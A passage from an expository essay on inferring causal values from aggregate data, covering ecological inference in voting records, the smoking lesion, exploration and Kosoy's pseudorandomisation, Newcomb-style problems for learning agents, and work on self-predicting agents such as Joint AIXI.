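*A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) gives the best-known later remedy. The method keeps each group's estimated rate in every precinct between 0% and 100%, which avoids what King calls impossible results, such as −20% of African Americans voting. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that it still assumes a group's behaviour is unrelated to its share of the precinct. Using the records of 5.1 million registered voters in North Carolina, they tested several methods, including a newer regression that adjusts for income, education, age, population density and distance from a city or university.

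| Share registered as Democrats | True figure | Goodman's regression | King's method | Adjusted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.5% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 17.6% |
| Black | 73.8% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Hispanic | 33.2% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 28.7% |

All three methods exaggerated the difference between Black and white voters. The adjustment helped most with Hispanic voters, who made up at most 27% of any precinct, so every estimate for them required a long extrapolation. But the adjustment also put the share of Black voters registered as Republicans at −4.1%, when the true figure was 2.8%. In a separate test in a Wisconsin congressional district, a simple regression line implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had backed the Republican candidate for the House.

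Another remedy is to estimate a range instead of a single number. Suppose a precinct has 100 voters, 90 of them Black, and 80 of the 100 choose the Democrat. At most 10 of those 80 votes came from the other voters, so between 70 and 80 came from Black voters. The Democrat therefore won between 78% and 89% of the Black vote, whatever the reason. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) combines such bounds with a version of Goodman's regression that lets a group's behaviour change with its share of the precinct, and reports a range.

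The same reasoning works for the lesion. Suppose the reasoner knows only u and p in each world and that every payoff lies between −100 and 1. Where p is 0.9 and u is −99.1, smoking must be worth between −100 and −99, and abstaining between −100 and −91. Where p is 0.1 and u is 0.1, smoking must be worth between −8 and 1, and abstaining between 0 and 1. With the two kinds of world weighted by 0.2 and 0.8, the causal value of smoking is between −26.4 and −19, and that of abstaining is between −20 and −17.4. These ranges exclude −111.5 and 12.5 but contain the true values, which are −19 for smoking and −20 for abstaining. Because the ranges overlap, the reasoner can't tell from them whether the agent should smoke.

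## Can an agent get usable values by randomising its own actions?

An agent can change its own action probabilities, for example by occasionally tossing a coin to decide whether to try an action it wouldn't otherwise take. This solves the zero-probability problem, because every action then has a ratio value. The least-squares values, however, exist only if p varies from world to world, and they can mislead if p varies together with something else that affects utility.

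### Known coins and unpredictable digits

Take the program whose actions pay 10 and 5. Suppose it prefers action 1 but explores one time in ten, when it picks either action with equal probability. It then takes action 1 with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 in every world, and the world-level utility is 9.75. As with the fair coin, both actions have the same ratio value, and least squares has only one equation to work with,

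0.95x + 0.05y = 9.75,

which holds for 10 and 5 but also for 9.5 and 14.5. Exploring more often would change the numbers in the equation without adding a second one.

Now suppose the program looks up a digit of π so far out that the reasoner has no time to calculate it. If the digit is even, the program takes action 1 with probability 0.95, and if it is odd, with probability 0.85. For the reasoner, the two cases are equally likely, so there are two equations:

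0.95x + 0.05y = 9.75,
0.85x + 0.15y = 9.25.

Subtracting gives 0.1(x − y) = 0.5, and the values are 10 and 5.

The known coin is still useful to someone who records each action with the payment from the same run. When p is constant, the average payment for each action in those records is its causal value, as in a randomised trial. The coin fails to give usable values only when the utility is world-level.

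An unpredictable digit can also keep a hidden cause, such as the lesion in the smoking problem, from distorting the values. If the digit alone decided whether p was 0.9 or 0.1, p would be unrelated to the lesion, and the least-squares values would be the causal ones, −19 for smoking and −20 for abstaining. But this works only if the agent can stop the lesion from affecting its choice.

### Kosoy's construction

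Kosoy described a general way to make an agent unpredictable in a follow-up post. It starts from a standard procedure for drawing an action with given target probabilities q. Let h be a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each action. The agent goes through the actions in order and takes the first action a for which

h_a ≤ q_a / (the total of q for a and all later actions).

With targets of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the thresholds are 0.5, 0.6 (0.3 / 0.5) and 1 (0.2 / 0.2). The agent takes the first action with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the third with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2.

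Kosoy then replaces the random numbers with a fixed function of the agent's input that only looks random. Let S be any efficient algorithm that selects some of the inputs, marking them 1 and the others 0. Let f be any function of the list h that doesn't change too steeply. The function h is pseudorandom if, for every such S and f,

|E[S × (f(h) − the average f would have if h were truly random)]| ≤ δ + Ld.

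Here δ is a negligible error, L is a limit on the steepness of f, and d is the precision of the imitation. In other words, a reasoner with limited time can't find a set of inputs on which h is noticeably higher, lower or more clustered than random numbers would be.

Kosoy proves that such functions exist by choosing the values of h at random. If the inputs are spread thinly enough, the resulting function passes every test with probability 1. The proof doesn't supply a function that an agent could run. The agent also needs an advantage over the predictor, such as more computing time, because an efficient algorithm that can calculate h can also select the inputs where h is large.

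The main theorem puts a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[pp^t], or rather of the predictor's estimate of it. Suppose there are n actions and the agent's targets never fall below some minimum ζ, even if they depend on random advice. Then the smallest eigenvalue is at least

ζⁿ / (n(n + 1)),

apart from a shortfall that is small on average. If the imitation is precise enough compared with ζ, there is an optimal predictor that meets this bound on every input.

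The case of two actions with ζ = 0.1 shows why this works. The agent takes action 1 when h_1 is at most q_1, which always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. It is therefore certain to take action 1 when h_1 is below 0.1 and action 2 when h_1 is above 0.9, and each of these happens on about a tenth of inputs. The predictor can't distinguish these inputs from the rest, so its estimate averages over all of them. The two groups contribute 0.1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix and nothing to the other entries. A matrix with only these contributions would multiply every list by 0.1. The remaining inputs contribute averages of squares, which can't lower an eigenvalue, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least about 0.1.

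Kosoy's general bound is much weaker, at 0.01 / 6, or about 0.0017. With ten actions and a minimum probability of 0.05, it is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, which would allow errors to grow by a factor of 10¹⁵. The theorem therefore establishes that the matrix is invertible but helps little in choosing ζ. A larger ζ makes the values more stable but reduces utility. For example, if the program's owner has it take action 2 one time in ten, utility falls by an average of 0.5 per run.

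The construction also changes what least squares measures. Suppose q depends only on the world and the reasoner can't predict h at all. Once h is filled in, each case has a definite action, so the matrix is diagonal and the equation for action a becomes

E[q_a] u*_a = E[U_a q_a].

The least-squares value is now the outcome-level ratio value, with q in place of p. This gives the correct 10 and 5 for the owner's program. But if an agent's target for smoking is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, the values are −68.2 and −2.7, the same as under the ratio formula. Pseudorandomising the action makes the matrix invertible, but it doesn't remove a hidden cause that affects q.

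### A limit on self-prediction

Kosoy interprets the condition on the matrix as a limit on how well the agent can predict itself. The agent can still know its targets, as long as it can't work out h before evaluating its options.

Kosoy's second reason for wanting randomness was that good behaviour in games seemed to require "thermalizing" instead of maximising. A thermalizing agent takes better actions more often, and a number called the temperature sets how much more often. In the usual formula, an action's probability is proportional to e^(value/temperature). If two actions have values of 10 and 5, the agent takes the worse one 27% of the time at a temperature of 5, and 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1.

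Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that the idea was very similar to earlier proposals, including one of his own. He considered it basically the same as "playing chicken with the universe", which corresponds to a very low temperature. An agent that plays chicken immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. If its reasoning is consistent, it never finds such a proof, so it can go on treating each action as possible. Christiano added that he hadn't followed the proofs closely.

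Kosoy replied that the post was more or less a formal version of Christiano's ideas. It was more complicated because the model of mathematical intuition was itself random, so the definition needed a matrix. Kosoy also planned to have the agent choose a "logical policy" instead of an action, so that it would behave more like an updateless agent than a causal one.

Newcomb's problem shows why that change matters. Suppose an agent's target for taking only the closed box is 0.9, and the predictor, which knows this target but can't calculate h, fills the box with probability 0.9. Then taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000. If the predictor can calculate h, it foresees the action, and the values are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Under least squares, taking one box therefore has the higher value only when the predictor can foresee an action that the reasoner can't.

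### When the predictor doesn't foresee exploration

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* examines a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor will do. The predictor knows roughly how the agent usually behaves, but it can't tell when the agent is about to explore.

| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
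|---|---|---|
| Predictor expects one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor expects both | $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent normally takes one box. When it explores by taking both, the closed box is still full, so it gets $1,001,000. It concludes that taking both is better and makes that its normal action. The predictor now expects this and leaves the closed box empty. Exploring by taking one box now yields nothing, so taking both still looks better by $1,000. Each estimate is correct for exploratory steps, but the agent's normal earnings have fallen from $1,000,000 a round to $1,000.

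*Predictable Exploration* describes the general problem that exploration reveals what happens if the agent takes an action unpredictably, but not what happens if it takes the action predictably. Exploring according to a source that others can easily predict could fix this only if the agent itself can't predict the source. Otherwise, the agent knows which action it will take and must again condition on actions that it is almost certain not to take.

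The agent can avoid this if it once knew less and uses its beliefs from that time. The agent in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* is a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It explores if, at an early stage k, it gave exploration a probability below some small number ε. If it now thinks it is very unlikely to take an action, it uses its stage-k estimate of the utility of exploring with that action. At stage k it knew roughly as little as the predictor, so its estimates from that stage associate exploring by taking both boxes with an empty box. Under reasonable assumptions, the agent then takes one box.

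However, the early estimate leaves out everything the agent has learned since. For example, taking both boxes might sometimes earn a large bonus, and the agent might discover whether the bonus is on offer only after stage k. It would then need to combine its later knowledge of the bonus with its earlier ignorance of its own action. The post uses a method from differential privacy, the study of releasing information from data without revealing particular facts, to construct a variable that carries as much of the later knowledge as possible while remaining independent, under the early beliefs, of what the agent will do.

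The author later added a notice at the top of the post saying it has major flaws. A comment explains that the theorem and examples work only with a different measure of how much knowledge to keep, one that doesn't condition on the action. The result also depends heavily on which information the agent receives initially, and rich information isn't enough. The post therefore describes the problem well but doesn't solve it.

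### Learners whose environment responds to their policy

Self-driving cars can face the same problem. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful driving may well give better results in this experiment. But once people know that a type of car always drives carefully, they may cut it off more often, which makes its journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

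*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a mathematical study of such situations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards depend on the state of the environment and the agent's action. In the paper, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy. Its agents estimate the value of each action from experience, never stop exploring, and increasingly favour the action that currently looks best.

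In this version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability p. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, while taking two pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise. The average reward is 10p for one box and 10p + 5 for two. Since two boxes average 5 more whatever p is, an agent that settles on a policy ends up taking two boxes and earning 5, whereas an agent that always took one box would earn 10.

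Least squares does better here if the reasoner is uncertain about p and the environment responds to it. The average reward of a policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is a straight line, so the least-squares values are 10 for one box and 5 for two. These are the rewards for always taking each option.

Bell and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, their agents can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, in which every action the agent takes is the best available given that policy. If rewards change continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but it need not be the best policy, as Newcomb's problem shows. The agents may also never converge to a ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, where Death goes to the city he expects the traveller to choose, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An agent that takes its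 favourite action almost every time can't converge to that policy. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which even agents that thermalize, with a temperature that falls slowly to zero, almost surely never converge.

Bell and colleagues' experiments had mixed results. In an uneven version of Death in Damascus, the best policy is to flee to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Thermalizing agents reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent copied the agent's probabilities, and the penalty for a loss was 10 times the reward for a win. In the five runs shown, agents that mostly took their favourite action kept switching favourites, in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspected that neither these agents nor thermalizing ones converge in this game, but couldn't prove it. They studied only simple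 algorithms that learn the values of actions, and noted that learning to predict the reward of a whole policy would avoid the problem in principle.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) use this difficulty to test agents, in environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in other circumstances. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on its own behaviour to do well on average across many such environments, so its score can measure that ability.

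*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the result about ratifiable policies. Its agent keeps a set of hypotheses without always assigning probabilities to them. It scores each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis and picks the policy with the highest score. It finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. The program is a proof of concept that handles only problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes, so it hasn't yet been tested on anything like the road.

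### Agents that predict their own actions

Recent theoretical work examines what happens when an agent learns to predict its own actions along with everything else. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans perfectly. It treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant called Joint AIXI, whose hypotheses predict both its actions and its observations.

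After each action, Joint AIXI multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the action. The ratio formula does the same with p_a. Wyeth and Hutter describe the resulting beliefs as a kind of evidential decision theory.

Wyeth and Hutter show that this can prevent the agent from learning a very simple environment, in which its reward always equals the action it has just taken, 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. But for some sequence of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI assigns to all the correct rewards taken together tends to zero as the sequence continues. No computer program could generate that sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever choose it. The failure arises partly because the agent's probabilities can add up to less than 1. With a standard correction for this, the agent eventually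 predicts any deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever actions it takes. Whether this result extends to random environments is an open question.

Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that also treat their own actions as evidence. To score every action, such an agent must give each one a positive probability after any history, a condition the researchers call a "grain of uncertainty". The agent can meet this condition without exploring, by including one hypothesis in which everything, even its own behaviour, is completely random. If the agent's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment, it acts exactly like an agent that doesn't model itself. This independence corresponds to zero covariance between U_a and p_a in the ratio formula.

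One of their examples shows how this evidence builds up. Two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose α is 0.1 and, at first, each round of defection halves the prior probability of a policy that would have defected every time. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

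0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ).

This is 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, so both agents defect four times and then start to cooperate. If α is too low, they never start to cooperate.

As such agents learn what they are going to do, the probability of any other action can shrink to zero, and they stop gathering evidence about it. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent may wrongly believe that any change of policy would be disastrous, and never discover the mistake because it never changes policy. Exploration would correct this belief unless the environment treats exploratory actions differently from other actions.

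When an action has probability zero, Meulemans and colleagues define the missing conditional probabilities as limits along a sequence of beliefs that all give the action some chance. In their example, an agent is nearly certain that it and its twin will both cooperate, and it gives the remaining probability ε to both defecting. However small ε becomes, the twin defects given that the agent does, so defecting is worth 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. But the limit depends on the sequence. If the agent instead gave ε to defecting while its twin cooperates, defecting would be worth 3. For one of their definitions of equilibrium, they determine the limit by supplying a distribution over possible worlds from outside, which represents facts such as shared genes or a designer's decision to train an agent against itself.
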